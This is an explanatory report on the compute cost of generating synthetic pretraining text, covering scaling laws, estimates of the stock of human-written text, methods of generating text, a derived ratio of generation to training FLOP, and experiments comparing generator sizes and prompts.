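# The compute cost of generating synthetic pretraining data

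## Why models are trained on generated text

Synthetic pretraining data is text that one language model has written or rewritten and that developers use to train another. A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It gets most of its abilities from pretraining, the long main stage of training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model to reduce its prediction errors over trillions of words. Until about 2023, people wrote nearly all of those words. Since then, developers have added growing amounts of generated text, even though generating it also takes computing power. They do this partly because the supply of human writing is finite while the computing power for training keeps growing.

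### Tokens, parameters and FLOP

Models read and write text as tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, or punctuation marks. One token is roughly three quarters of an English word. It takes up about four bytes of storage, according to *The Life of a Token* (2026), so a petabyte (10^15 bytes) of clean text holds about 250 trillion tokens.

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, usually billions of them. Compute is the amount of arithmetic a job takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Pretraining takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens of text takes about $C = 6ND$ FLOP. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, that comes to 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

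Organic text is written by people, and synthetic text is written by a model. The generator is the model that writes the synthetic text, and the trained model is the one that pretrains on it. The two models can differ greatly in size.

### How much text a training run needs

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best balance. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the results in three ways. All three fits showed nearly the same thing, that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion as compute increases. In practice, the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, which the field calls compute-optimal.

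They then tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had four times the parameters and less than a quarter of the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. The older advice, from Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, was to use a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. If that advice had held up, text would have run short much later.

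One of the three fits has a form that also shows what happens when text does run short:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss, the model's average prediction error. $E$ is the part that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the number of parameters grows, and the third shrinks as the number of tokens, $D$, grows. The two exponents are nearly equal, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses this to explain why the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the size of the compute budget. If $D$ stops growing, the third term stays constant. Adding parameters still lowers the loss for a while, but never below $E + B/D^{\beta}$.

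The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain than the finding that model size and training data should grow equally. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes that other groups have replicated roughly equal growth, but that one of them found a lower ratio to be best for higher-quality text. Developers also deliberately go far above 20, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run once it has users. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

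The rule also assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Most large models are now mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters, called the active parameters, for each token. Yandex's latest model, described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), has 80 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. Twenty tokens for each of the 80 billion parameters would be 1.6 trillion tokens, but Yandex used 17.5 trillion in the main stage of training alone.

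Even at 20 tokens per parameter, the need for text grows quickly. Since $C = 6ND$ and $N = D/20$, the compute-optimal amount of text is $D = \sqrt{20C/6}$, so 100 times the compute requires ten times the text. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to *AI in 2030*, a forecast by the research group Epoch AI. That alone would slightly more than double the need for text every year, and actual training datasets have grown even faster, 2.7-fold a year. Text on the web grows far more slowly, at an estimated 0 to 10% a year (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, *Will we run out of data?*, 2022, revised 2024).

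Demand for text is growing so much faster than the supply that demand must eventually exceed supply, whatever the starting sizes. A run beyond that point is data-bound, meaning that its developer has less organic text than the compute could usefully train on. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) divide the available organic tokens by the compute-optimal number, and a run is data-bound when this ratio is below one. They consider a ratio of 10% realistic for the next generation of frontier models, reasoning that a hundred times more compute needs ten times more text and that the organic supply will barely grow. Their estimate assumes that today's frontier runs already use about all the text there is, and whether they do depends on the size of the stock.

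### How much text people have written

Villalobos and colleagues, who work mostly at Epoch AI, first estimate that the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, contains 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. They use Google's index as a guide to its size, at about 250 billion pages with some 7,000 bytes of plain text each. They then convert bytes to tokens at four bytes per token, carrying the uncertainty in each number through the calculation. Common Crawl, the open archive from which most public datasets come, holds about 130 trillion of those 510 trillion tokens.

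Villalobos and colleagues adjust their estimate of the stock of text for quality and repetition. Much web text is poor, and they judge that developers can use between 10% and 40% of it without clearly hurting the model. They then scale up the remainder by at most a factor of five, because a model still gains something from repeated passes over the same text. The summary of the revised paper, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion.

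The 300 trillion effective tokens already include the benefit of repetition, so repeating the text can't add to that total. The distinct text is 10% to 40% of 510 trillion tokens, or only about 50 to 200 trillion.

The estimate excludes private messages and closed social platforms, which might each hold about a quadrillion tokens but would raise privacy and legal problems if used. It also excludes images, video and model-generated text.

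In 2022, the same researchers counted only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to use it up by 2024. They revised these estimates after other groups showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better training text than curated books and papers, and that training on the same text a few times does little harm. In 2025, Epoch AI repeated the revised range of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* also counts images, audio and video, and estimates a total of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens. This range is wide partly because it is unclear how many text tokens an image is worth.

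Under the 2024 forecast, a single training run will use the whole effective stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028 and at about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach 10^29 FLOP by 2030. By the square-root formula, the compute-optimal amount of text for such a run is about 580 trillion tokens, so Yu and Xiong's ratio would be about one half. If the developer trains on five times more tokens per parameter than the rule, to get a model that is cheaper to run, the ratio falls to about a quarter. So 10% looks pessimistic for a developer with access to the whole stock. If the stock is 1,000 trillion tokens, the top of the interval, the compute-optimal run would not be data-bound.

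However, hardly anyone has access to the whole stock. If the same 10% to 40% of Common Crawl is usable, that leaves between 13 and 52 trillion distinct tokens, and published training runs are already at that scale. Arcee AI's largest model was trained on 17 trillion tokens, some of them synthetic, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

Some of the shortage also comes from how web pages are collected and filtered. Yandex, which owns a search engine, looked up web pages that helped to answer its factual test questions and found that more than 60% of those pages were missing from its final corpus. The company had never collected some of them, and its filters had removed others. Better crawling and filtering would recover part of the missing text, probably at less cost than generating new text, but wouldn't increase the amount of human-written text that exists.

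A developer who reaches the limit of available text can keep enlarging the model without adding text, but Villalobos and colleagues expect progress to flatten after at most about two more orders of magnitude of compute. The developer can also repeat the text, which works for a few passes with diminishing returns, or train on images and video, which may or may not teach a model much about language. The remaining option is to generate text.

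### Three ways of generating text

The most common method is rephrasing, in which the generator rewrites an existing document without changing its content. The Yandex report gives the example of a short passage saying that Peter I founded Saint Petersburg in 1703 and that the city remained the capital until 1918. In one rewrite, a guide on a riverboat tells tourists these two facts, and another presents them in the style of a medieval chronicle. Rephrasing can also change the format, so a third version is a question about the century in which Peter founded the city, followed by the answer, the eighteenth. The method needs a prompt, a generator and a source dataset. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) varies all three and uses the best combination to produce an open corpus of 486 billion tokens. A rewrite is usually about as long as its source, and Yu and Xiong penalise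 their generator for exceeding 1.25 times the source's length.

Alternatively, the generator can write from a topic prompt, without a source document. A developer might ask for a two-page textbook section for secondary-school pupils on why bridges need expansion joints, then change the topic and the kind of reader for the next request. An early example was Microsoft's Phi-1 (2023), a small model that matched much larger ones at writing code. It learned from about 1 billion tokens of generated textbooks and exercises and some 6 billion tokens of filtered web material. For its successor, Phi-1.5, synthetic textbooks made up most of the corpus. With this method, the facts come from the generator's parameters, so its mistakes enter the corpus too. Someone also has to supply the topics. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (2026), Tramel, a researcher at the chipmaker NVIDIA, argues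 that a list of everything a model should know would be endless, and points out that later Phi models went back to mixing in web text. Developers still use the method alongside others. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline for a Korean model that combines topic-based writing with generation from source documents.

The third method works backwards from a source passage to a question that the passage could prompt, then generates a chain of reasoning and an answer. Tramel's example begins with a few lines on the Diels–Alder reaction, in which two molecules join to form a ring. The generator uses these lines to write a question about what two particular compounds will produce. A model then reasons its way to the product without seeing the passage, so it cannot copy the answer.

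*It's All Training* (2026), from the company Pleias and several universities, describes giving a reasoning model both the source passage and a related one, which ties the answer to a source. A fifth of the questions deliberately have no straightforward answer, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to give one every time. The resulting corpus, SYNTH, has almost 80 billion tokens, while the passages selected from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles as its source total about 80 million. That is close to a thousand generated tokens for each source token, although part of the corpus, such as the arithmetic and the creative writing, comes from other templates.

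Training on rewrites of a page can teach a model more than repeating the original, even though the rewrites contain no new facts. Yandex tested this in short training runs on a fixed set of encyclopedia pages. Repeating the original pages gave a score of 59.5% on questions about their content. Mixing in rewrites added 4.6 percentage points, and mixing in both rewrites and questions added 6.9. This is probably because a model learns a fact more reliably when it is trained on several wordings of it.

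If each generation of models trains only on the output of the previous one, rare content disappears and the text becomes more uniform, an effect called model collapse. Developers mostly avoid this by keeping organic text in the training data.

### From billions of tokens to trillions

Cosmopedia, an open corpus released in February 2024, had 25 billion synthetic tokens. Within about a year, Microsoft had used about 400 billion to train Phi-4, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC contained 1.9 trillion. By February 2026, the data company DatologyAI had generated more than 8 trillion tokens for Arcee's models, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text.

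Generating all of this text used chips that could have been training models instead, and the compute required already affects what developers do. When Yandex moved to longer training runs, the gains from its rewrites faded. Its remedy was to rewrite a much broader set of factual web pages, but it had enough compute for only about 30% of them.

Estimates of the compute needed to generate synthetic training text differ widely. Tramel works through a case in which generation takes about 15% as much compute as training. In a 2024 calculation that it called very speculative, Epoch AI assumed that a model would have to reason step by step to produce text good enough for training a stronger model, and found that generation would then take about as much compute as the training itself. At 15%, developers can make up for a shortage of human writing with little extra compute. If generation takes as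 much compute as training or more, developers who turn to synthetic text will run short of compute instead. This report examines how much compute generation takes and whether that limits the use of synthetic text.

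## Counting the FLOP behind one synthetic token

Tramel's 15% and Epoch AI's rough parity can both be right, because the compute behind a synthetic token depends on which model generates it and how. The easiest way to compare the two estimates is with the generation-to-training ratio, ρ (rho), which is the FLOP a developer uses to make and check synthetic tokens divided by the FLOP used to train on them. When ρ is 0.15, making and checking the text adds 15% to the compute used to train on it. About half a dozen inputs determine ρ, and a developer knows most of them before generating anything.

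### Two FLOP to run a model, six to train it

A language model's parameters are mostly the entries of large matrices. To process one token, the computer represents it as a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass (one complete pass through the model) takes about $2N$ FLOP per token for a model with $N$ parameters. A model with 3 billion parameters takes about 6 billion FLOP per token.

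Training begins with the same forward pass, which ends in a prediction of the next token. A backward pass then calculates how a small change in each parameter would have changed the prediction error. It goes through the matrices in reverse order and does two multiplications at each. One calculates how to adjust the parameters in that matrix, and the other carries the error signal back to the matrix before it. Each takes as much arithmetic as the forward multiplication did, so the backward pass takes $4N$ FLOP per token and training takes $6N$. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, derives both numbers this way. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used them earlier, and the formula $C = 6ND$ follows from them.

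Training a model on a token takes about three times as much compute as having a model of the same size process or generate it. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses this factor of three to compare the compute a company uses for training with the compute it uses to serve users. The factor is approximate because the ratio of backward-pass to forward-pass compute varies by network. Epoch AI estimates that it ranges from one to three, and is close to two for deep networks trained on large batches.

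Saving memory can also raise the factor. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and for a large model these can fill tens of terabytes, so developers often discard some of them and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole forward pass would bring training to $8N$ FLOP per token. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025), a study of training small models to operate websites, counts a training token as four forward passes, probably for this reason. That convention would make every ratio below a quarter lower, but the usual one leaves out the repeated work.

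For small models, it matters which parameters $N$ includes. The last matrix in a model produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their count. According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), the omission understates the FLOP by roughly 10% for the larger models in that comparison and by roughly 90% for the smallest. Many generators are small, so their $N$ should include the last matrix.

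### When the length of the text matters

The $2N$ covers only the multiplications by parameters. Nearly all language models are transformers, which also compare each token with the tokens before it, a step called attention. These comparisons take more arithmetic as the context gets longer, that is, as the model has more tokens in view. Kaplan and colleagues add them as a second term:

$$C_{\text{forward}} \approx 2N + 2\,n_{\text{layer}}\,n_{\text{ctx}}\,d$$

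Here $n_{\text{layer}}$ is the number of layers, $n_{\text{ctx}}$ is the number of tokens in the context, and $d$ is the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents a token. In their models, $N$ is about $12\,n_{\text{layer}}\,d^2$, so the second term is $n_{\text{ctx}}/12d$ of the first. How To Scale Your Model counts more of the arithmetic in attention and assumes layers with more parameters, and gets $n_{\text{ctx}}/8d$. By that count, attention takes as much compute as everything else once the context reaches $8d$ tokens. That is about 64,000 tokens for a model of width 8,000, and about 37,000 for Google's Gemma 27B, whose width is 4,608.

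Rephrasing a web page involves much shorter sequences than these. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the average source document has 1,243 tokens and the average rewrite has 708. Even the last token of such a rewrite attends to only about 2,000 tokens, which would add about 5% to its FLOP count in a model as wide as Gemma 27B. Training also uses compute for attention, usually over sequences of several thousand tokens, so omitting attention from both the generation and training counts hardly changes ρ.

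The $2N$ rule underestimates the compute for long reasoning because it leaves out attention. With 16,000 tokens in context, attention adds about half to the FLOP of a forward pass in a model with a width of 4,096. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), which deals with small models and long contexts, replaces $2N$ with $2N(1 + c_1N^{-1/3} + c_2N^{-2/3})$. The two correction terms shrink as the model grows. For ordinary rephrasing $2N$ is good enough, but estimates for a generator that reasons for tens of thousands of tokens should include attention.

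### Why only active parameters count

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small routing network chooses one or a few of them for each token. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so $N$ should be the number of active parameters, those used for each token. The unused experts still take up memory, and routing tokens to experts on different chips takes time, but neither adds noticeably to the FLOP. The mixture-of-experts model in *It's All Training* has 16 experts per layer and uses one at a time, which leaves 1.05 billion active parameters out of 13.2 billion. Training it on one token takes 6.3 billion FLOP. Using the total parameter count would give 79 billion, more than twelve times as much.

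For developers of such sparse models, generating synthetic text therefore takes more compute relative to training. Suppose a dense 3-billion-parameter generator reads one token for every token it writes, using 12 billion FLOP per token written. Training a dense 80-billion-parameter model on that token would take 480 billion FLOP, so generation would add 2.5% to the training compute. Yandex's 80-billion-parameter model has about 3 billion active parameters and needs only 18 billion FLOP to train on the token, so the same generator would add two thirds. To keep generation small relative to training, the developer would have to make the generator sparse or small as well.

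### What the generator does for each token it writes

A generator works in two phases. During prefill, it processes the prompt, usually an instruction and a source document, in parallel. During decoding, it generates its output one token at a time. The KV cache stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens, so the generator doesn't have to reprocess the entire text for each new token. Each prompt or output token therefore goes through the model only once, which takes about $2N_g$ FLOP, where $N_g$ is the number of active parameters in the generator.

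Prefill and decoding can take different amounts of time for the same FLOP. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares the two phases by the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence. That chain is one forward pass for prefill, however long the prompt is, and one forward pass per generated token for decoding. Decoding therefore often uses chips less efficiently, which increases chip-hours but not FLOP.

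Let $a$ be the number of input tokens that the generator reads for each output token. The average rewrite in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* has 1,243 input tokens, not counting the instruction, and 708 output tokens, so $a$ is about 1.8. Questions are usually much shorter than their sources, which makes $a$ large. If a generator reads a 2,000-token page to write a 100-token question and answer, $a$ is 20.

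Some generators also write text that nobody trains on. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* tests a prompt called Guided Rewrite, which tells the generator to reason about the document and plan a better version before writing it. If the developer deletes this reasoning, the generator has still spent a forward pass on each of its tokens. Let $h$ be the number of discarded reasoning tokens per output token. Reasoning that stays in the corpus counts as ordinary output, as in the Pleias corpus SYNTH, which includes its reasoning traces as training text.

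Generating each output token therefore takes $2N_g(a + 1 + h)$ FLOP. The developer then filters the output and keeps only a fraction $y$ of the tokens, called the yield. Rejected tokens take just as much compute to generate, so each kept token requires $2N_g(a + 1 + h)/y$ FLOP. Vattikonda and colleagues count compute this way. They had a 70-billion-parameter model attempt web tasks and trained an 8-billion-parameter model only on the successful attempts, but they included the failed attempts in the dataset's compute.

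### The ratio

Training on a token once costs $6N_t$ FLOP, where $N_t$ is the number of active parameters in the trained model. A developer may train on the same token several times, by running several epochs or by using the corpus for several models. If $u$ is the total number of times, the training cost is $6N_tu$, and the ratio before verification is

$$\rho = \frac{2N_g(a+1+h)/y}{6N_t u} = \frac{N_g\,(a+1+h)}{3\,N_t\,u\,y}$$

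This form is the report's own assembly of standard approximations. The closest published formula comes from Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), who study how much of a training corpus should consist of rewrites in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. For a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens, of which a fraction $R$ are rewrites by a model with $N_r$ parameters, they put the total compute at

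$$C_{\text{total}} = 6ND + 2N_rDR + 2N_rDR$$

The second term is for reading the sources and the third for writing the rewrites. Dividing their sum by $6NDR$, the compute used to train on the rewrites, gives $2N_r/3N$, which is the formula for ρ with $a$, $y$ and $u$ equal to one and $h$ equal to zero. These values mean that each rewrite is as long as its source, the instruction is too short to matter, no text is discarded, and all the generation compute is counted against a single training run. Roberts and colleagues explicitly state the assumptions about length and the single training run. They also assume that arithmetic, rather than memory speed, limits generation, which they consider realistic for short texts in large batches.

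Under these assumptions, ρ is two thirds when a model rewrites text for another model of the same size. Because ρ applies to each rewritten token, the compute added to a whole run also depends on how much of its text is synthetic. If a third of the training tokens are rewrites, generating them increases the run's total compute by about 22%.

Published compute budgets do not always include generation. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) trains models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 16 paraphrases of each document, written by a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and leaves the paraphrasing out of the training compute. The stated reason is that paraphrasing can run separately from the training loop, which justifies excluding it from training time but not from total compute. If the paraphrases are as long as their sources, ρ is about 1.9 for a single run of the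 largest model and about 80 for the smallest. The ratio for the whole project is lower because the same paraphrases served many runs, but a reader who takes the published budgets as total compute could still underestimate it by a lot.

The formula also leaves out the compute used to train the generator. In the largest experiment by Roberts and colleagues, a training run of $10^{22}$ FLOP used rewrites from a model that had taken about $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train, or 11 times as much. Counting all of that toward one run would make nearly any synthetic corpus seem to require an unreasonable amount of compute. Leaving it out is fair if the generator already exists and has other uses, as most do.

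*Distillation Scaling Laws* studies a related method, in which a small model learns to match a large model's probabilities for each next token, and counts compute both with and without the large model's training. When that training is included, ordinary training on text always produces a better small model for the same compute. A developer who has to train a generator specially should therefore include that training compute in ρ.

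### Adding the cost of checking

Checking generated text often requires another model. Let $N_v$ be its active parameters, and $b$ the number of tokens it processes for each token the generator outputs. The checker processes the rejected text as well, so the yield applies to both models:

$$\rho = \frac{N_g\,(a+1+h) + N_v\,b}{3\,N_t\,u\,y}$$

If the checker reads only the output and returns a score, $b$ is one. If it compares the output with the source, $b$ is $a + 1$, and any reasoning it writes before its verdict adds to that.

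Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) count compute in the same way for chess-playing models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They count $2N$ FLOP for each token that a model reads or writes while attempting a puzzle, and another $2N$ for a second model of the same size that scores the same tokens. A checker as large as the generator would thus double the compute needed to make the text if it processed every token the generator does.

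Checking can also take very little compute. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered dangerous biology out of web text by running a small classifier only on documents that a keyword list had flagged, which took an estimated 0.83% of the training FLOP.

### Three cases

Training a model with 13 billion active parameters on one synthetic token takes 78 billion FLOP, assuming a single pass through the text. The three generators below differ in size and in how much work they do, and none of the figures include the compute used for checking. The inputs are illustrative, and real yields vary widely.

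| Generator | $a$ | $h$ | $y$ | FLOP per kept token | ρ | Generation's share of total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, rephrasing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 12 billion | 0.15 | 13% |
| 70 billion, rephrasing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 280 billion | 3.6 | 78% |
| 37 billion active, reasoning | 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 1,628 billion | 21 | 95% |

The small rephraser reads one token for each token it writes, and each token read or written takes 6 billion FLOP. Generating a trillion tokens this way would take 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, and training on them would take 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Generation would therefore use about 15% as much compute as training, which matches Tramel's figure.

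If a 70-billion-parameter generator does the same job, generation takes more than three quarters of the total compute. The developer could have used that compute to train on 3.6 times as many additional tokens, if enough text had existed.

The reasoning generator is about half that size, but it processes five and a half tokens for each one it outputs, and the filter rejects three quarters of the output. Generating a trillion tokens that pass the filter would take 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train the 13-billion-parameter model on 21 trillion tokens of existing text. That is too much compute for bulk text, but it could still make sense for a few billion tokens of difficult mathematics, since a high ρ on a small part of the corpus adds little to the total. If 1% of the training tokens take 21 times as much compute to generate as to train on, the run needs 21% more compute.

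### Which inputs matter most

The reasoning generator's ratio, ρ, is about 136 times that of the small rephraser. Generator size accounts for a factor of 12.3, yield for 4, and reading and reasoning together for 2.75. These factors multiply, so waste uses much more compute with a large generator. If we change one input at a time in the reasoning case, a yield of 100% would lower ρ from 21 to 5.2, and removing the discarded reasoning would lower it to 5.7. Switching to a 3-billion-parameter generator would lower it to 1.7, if the yield stayed the same.

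A smaller generator probably would not produce equally useful text for hard problems, since it makes more mistakes on them. Rephrasing loses much less quality with a small generator because the source already contains the facts, so it is worth knowing precisely how small the generator can be before its text stops being useful.

Model size has the largest effect in this comparison, but the amount of discarded reasoning has no natural limit. With 20 discarded tokens per output token instead of four, ρ in the third case would be over 80, and attention over the longer context would raise it further.

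A larger trained model, by contrast, lowers all three ratios. With 130 billion active parameters instead of 13 billion, they fall by a factor of ten, to 0.015, 0.36 and 2.1. Roberts and colleagues find that the best share of rewrites in the training text rises with the compute budget, from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22 on a broad collection of web text. This fits with rewriting needing less compute relative to training as the trained model grows.

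Yu and Xiong report that their pipeline, including training the generator, took 26.7% of the total compute for a trained model of 400 million parameters and 19.2% for one of 1.1 billion. The ratios of pipeline compute to the remaining compute were therefore 0.36 and 0.24. The 2.75-fold increase in the trained model's size would alone have lowered the ratio to 0.13, so the compute for some other steps must have grown too. Using a larger trained model lowers ρ only if developers don't also use a larger generator.

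### Reading a prompt once

A developer can lower $a$ by having the generator reuse its work on prompts. Suppose the same 500-token instruction precedes each 1,243-token document, and each rewrite has 708 tokens. Then $a$ is about 2.5. If the generator processes the instruction once and reuses its part of the KV cache for every document, $a$ falls back to 1.8. This works only for text at the beginning of the prompt, because the intermediate results for each token depend on everything before it.

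The saving is larger when the generator writes several versions of the same document. If the prompt puts the document before the style instruction, the generator has to read the document only once. With 16 versions, $a$ falls from 1.8 to about 0.11, plus a little for the short instructions. For the 3-billion-parameter rephraser and the 13-billion-parameter trained model, that lowers ρ from 0.21 to about 0.09.

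It cannot go much lower, because writing alone accounts for 0.08. Caching hardly matters for a generator that reasons at length. Removing all the reading from the third case would only lower ρ from 21 to 19. The cache also takes up memory. In an example from How To Scale Your Model, a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192 needs 8 gigabytes to cache 8,000 tokens.

### Using the same corpus again

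Generating the text takes the same compute however often a developer trains on it, so ρ is inversely proportional to $u$. Training three equally large models for two epochs each makes $u$ six, which lowers the 70-billion-parameter rephraser's ratio from 3.6 to 0.6. If the models differ in size, the product $N_tu$ becomes a sum of model sizes, with one term for each training pass over the text.

*It's All Training*, for example, describes four models trained on SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens. The smallest, with 56 million parameters, trained on about 180 billion tokens, and models with 321 million and 594 million parameters trained on 199 billion and 158 billion. The mixture-of-experts model stopped at about 50 billion, before finishing its first pass. Together, the four runs made roughly seven passes through the corpus. They used about 4.6 times as much training compute as one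 pass by the 594-million-parameter model, so their joint ρ is lower by the same factor.

Reusing a corpus across models is worth more than reusing it across epochs, although both have the same effect on ρ. A second epoch halves ρ only because it doubles the training compute, and the model learns less from text it has already seen. When several models share a corpus, the text is new to each of them but only has to be generated once.

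Rewrites can also be shared beyond the company that generated them. For their largest experiments, Roberts and colleagues used rewrites from FinePhrase, an open corpus that Hugging Face had already generated. They still counted the full compute of generating those rewrites toward each training run, although they had only downloaded them.

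## How large the generator has to be

ρ is proportional to the generator's size, so replacing a 70-billion-parameter rephraser with a 3-billion-parameter one cuts the compute for generation by a factor of 23. That only helps if the trained model learns about as much from the smaller generator's text. Several groups have tested this for rephrasing, and in their experiments a larger generator stops helping somewhere between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. There is less evidence for text that has to contain something its source does not, and the results are more mixed.

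### Experiments on rephrasing

DatologyAI compared generators while developing the rephrasing method described in *BeyondWeb* (2025). The method rewrites filtered web pages in many formats and styles, such as question-and-answer pairs or text with a more instructional tone. The headline results deserve some caution because DatologyAI sells data curation and the paper calls the platform behind the method a product.

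DatologyAI trained models with 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens of different data mixtures and tested them on 14 benchmarks. The model trained on BeyondWeb averaged 63.7%. A model trained on RedPajama, an open web corpus, averaged 56.6%, and one trained partly on the synthetic text that NVIDIA made from high-quality pages for Nemotron-CC averaged 61.1%. The BeyondWeb model matched the RedPajama model's final score after 23.2 billion tokens, a 7.7-fold speed-up, and the Nemotron model's score after 66.2 billion, a 2.7-fold speed-up.

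The speed-ups leave out the compute for generation. If 40% of the tokens were synthetic, as in the mixtures for the rival corpora, and an 8-billion-parameter model wrote them from sources as long as its output, generation would add 27% to the training compute. The 7.7-fold speed-up over RedPajama would fall to about 6.1-fold, or to 7.0-fold with a 3-billion-parameter generator. The choice of baseline probably matters more. DatologyAI picked RedPajama because it has had very little filtering, whereas BeyondWeb starts from a filtered selection of a better corpus, so some of the 7.7-fold speed-up must come from the filtering. The 2.7-fold speed-up is closer to a comparison of two synthetic corpora.

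To test generator size, DatologyAI had Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters each generate 10 billion tokens by rephrasing the same web text. It mixed each set with 10 billion tokens of the original text and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the result. Training twice on the original text gave an average score of 45.5%. Adding rephrased text raised the score to 47.3% with the 1-billion-parameter generator, 48.8% with the 3-billion one and 49.2% with the 8-billion one. The 8-billion generator uses 2.7 times as much compute per token as the 3-billion one and adds 0.4 points.

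A generator's benchmark score didn't predict how useful its rewrites were. DatologyAI also tried four generators from different developers, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest benchmark score (59.6%), but the model trained on its rewrites scored highest (49.9%). Mistral-7B scored 66.0%, and the model trained on its rewrites scored lowest (48.9%). With only four generators and a one-point spread, this is weak evidence that worse models rephrase better, but decent evidence that a developer gains little by choosing the generator with the best scores.

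Researchers at Hugging Face ran a larger comparison for *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, generating over a trillion tokens. For each combination of prompt, generator and source text, they trained a new model on 21 billion tokens, normally half rewrites and half original web pages. The score is an average over 12 benchmarks. To vary only the generator's size, they used five of Google's Gemma 3 models with a prompt that turns a page into a mathematical word problem and its solution. The last column gives ρ for the largest trained model, assuming that the rewrites are as long as their sources.

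| Generator | Score, 0.5-billion trained model | 1.2 billion | 2.9 billion | 6.2 billion | ρ at 6.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 10.96 | 13.80 | 13.80 | 14.39 | 0.03 |
| 1 billion | 12.14 | 15.31 | 15.97 | 16.85 | 0.11 |
| 4 billion | 11.50 | 15.06 | 14.75 | 16.69 | 0.43 |
| 12 billion | 11.49 | 14.68 | 16.40 | 17.06 | 1.3 |
| 27 billion | 11.50 | 14.76 | 15.72 | 16.69 | 2.9 |

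The 270-million-parameter generator is clearly too small. Above 1 billion parameters, scores don't improve steadily with generator size, even though ρ rises 27-fold. The 1-billion-parameter generator is best for the two smaller trained models, and the 12-billion-parameter generator is best for the two larger ones, by 0.43 and 0.21 points. Changing the random seed moved scores by 0.16 to 0.49 points, so those two leads could easily be due to chance. They could also mean that larger models benefit from larger generators, but the largest trained model had 6.2 billion parameters, which is too small to tell whether such a trend exists.

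Using a smaller generator saves proportionally less GPU time than FLOP. The researchers found that moving up to 12 or 27 billion parameters multiplied GPU time by 5 to 10, while FLOP per token grew 12- or 27-fold. Small models probably use GPUs less efficiently.

### What mattered more than size

In the same experiments, the prompt mattered far more than the generator's size. With a 1-billion-parameter generator, the trained model's score ranged from 11.81 for a prompt that extracts knowledge into textbook-like passages to 15.31 for one that writes word problems. With the prompt fixed, the score varied by only 0.63 points across generators of 1 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers tested eight prompts from earlier work and four of their own, which turn a page into a word problem, a table with a question, a list of frequently asked questions or a tutorial. All four new prompts beat DCLM,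 the best ordinary web corpus they tried, which scored 13.77. Of the eight older prompts, only the one that generates varied questions and answers clearly beat DCLM, scoring 14.58.

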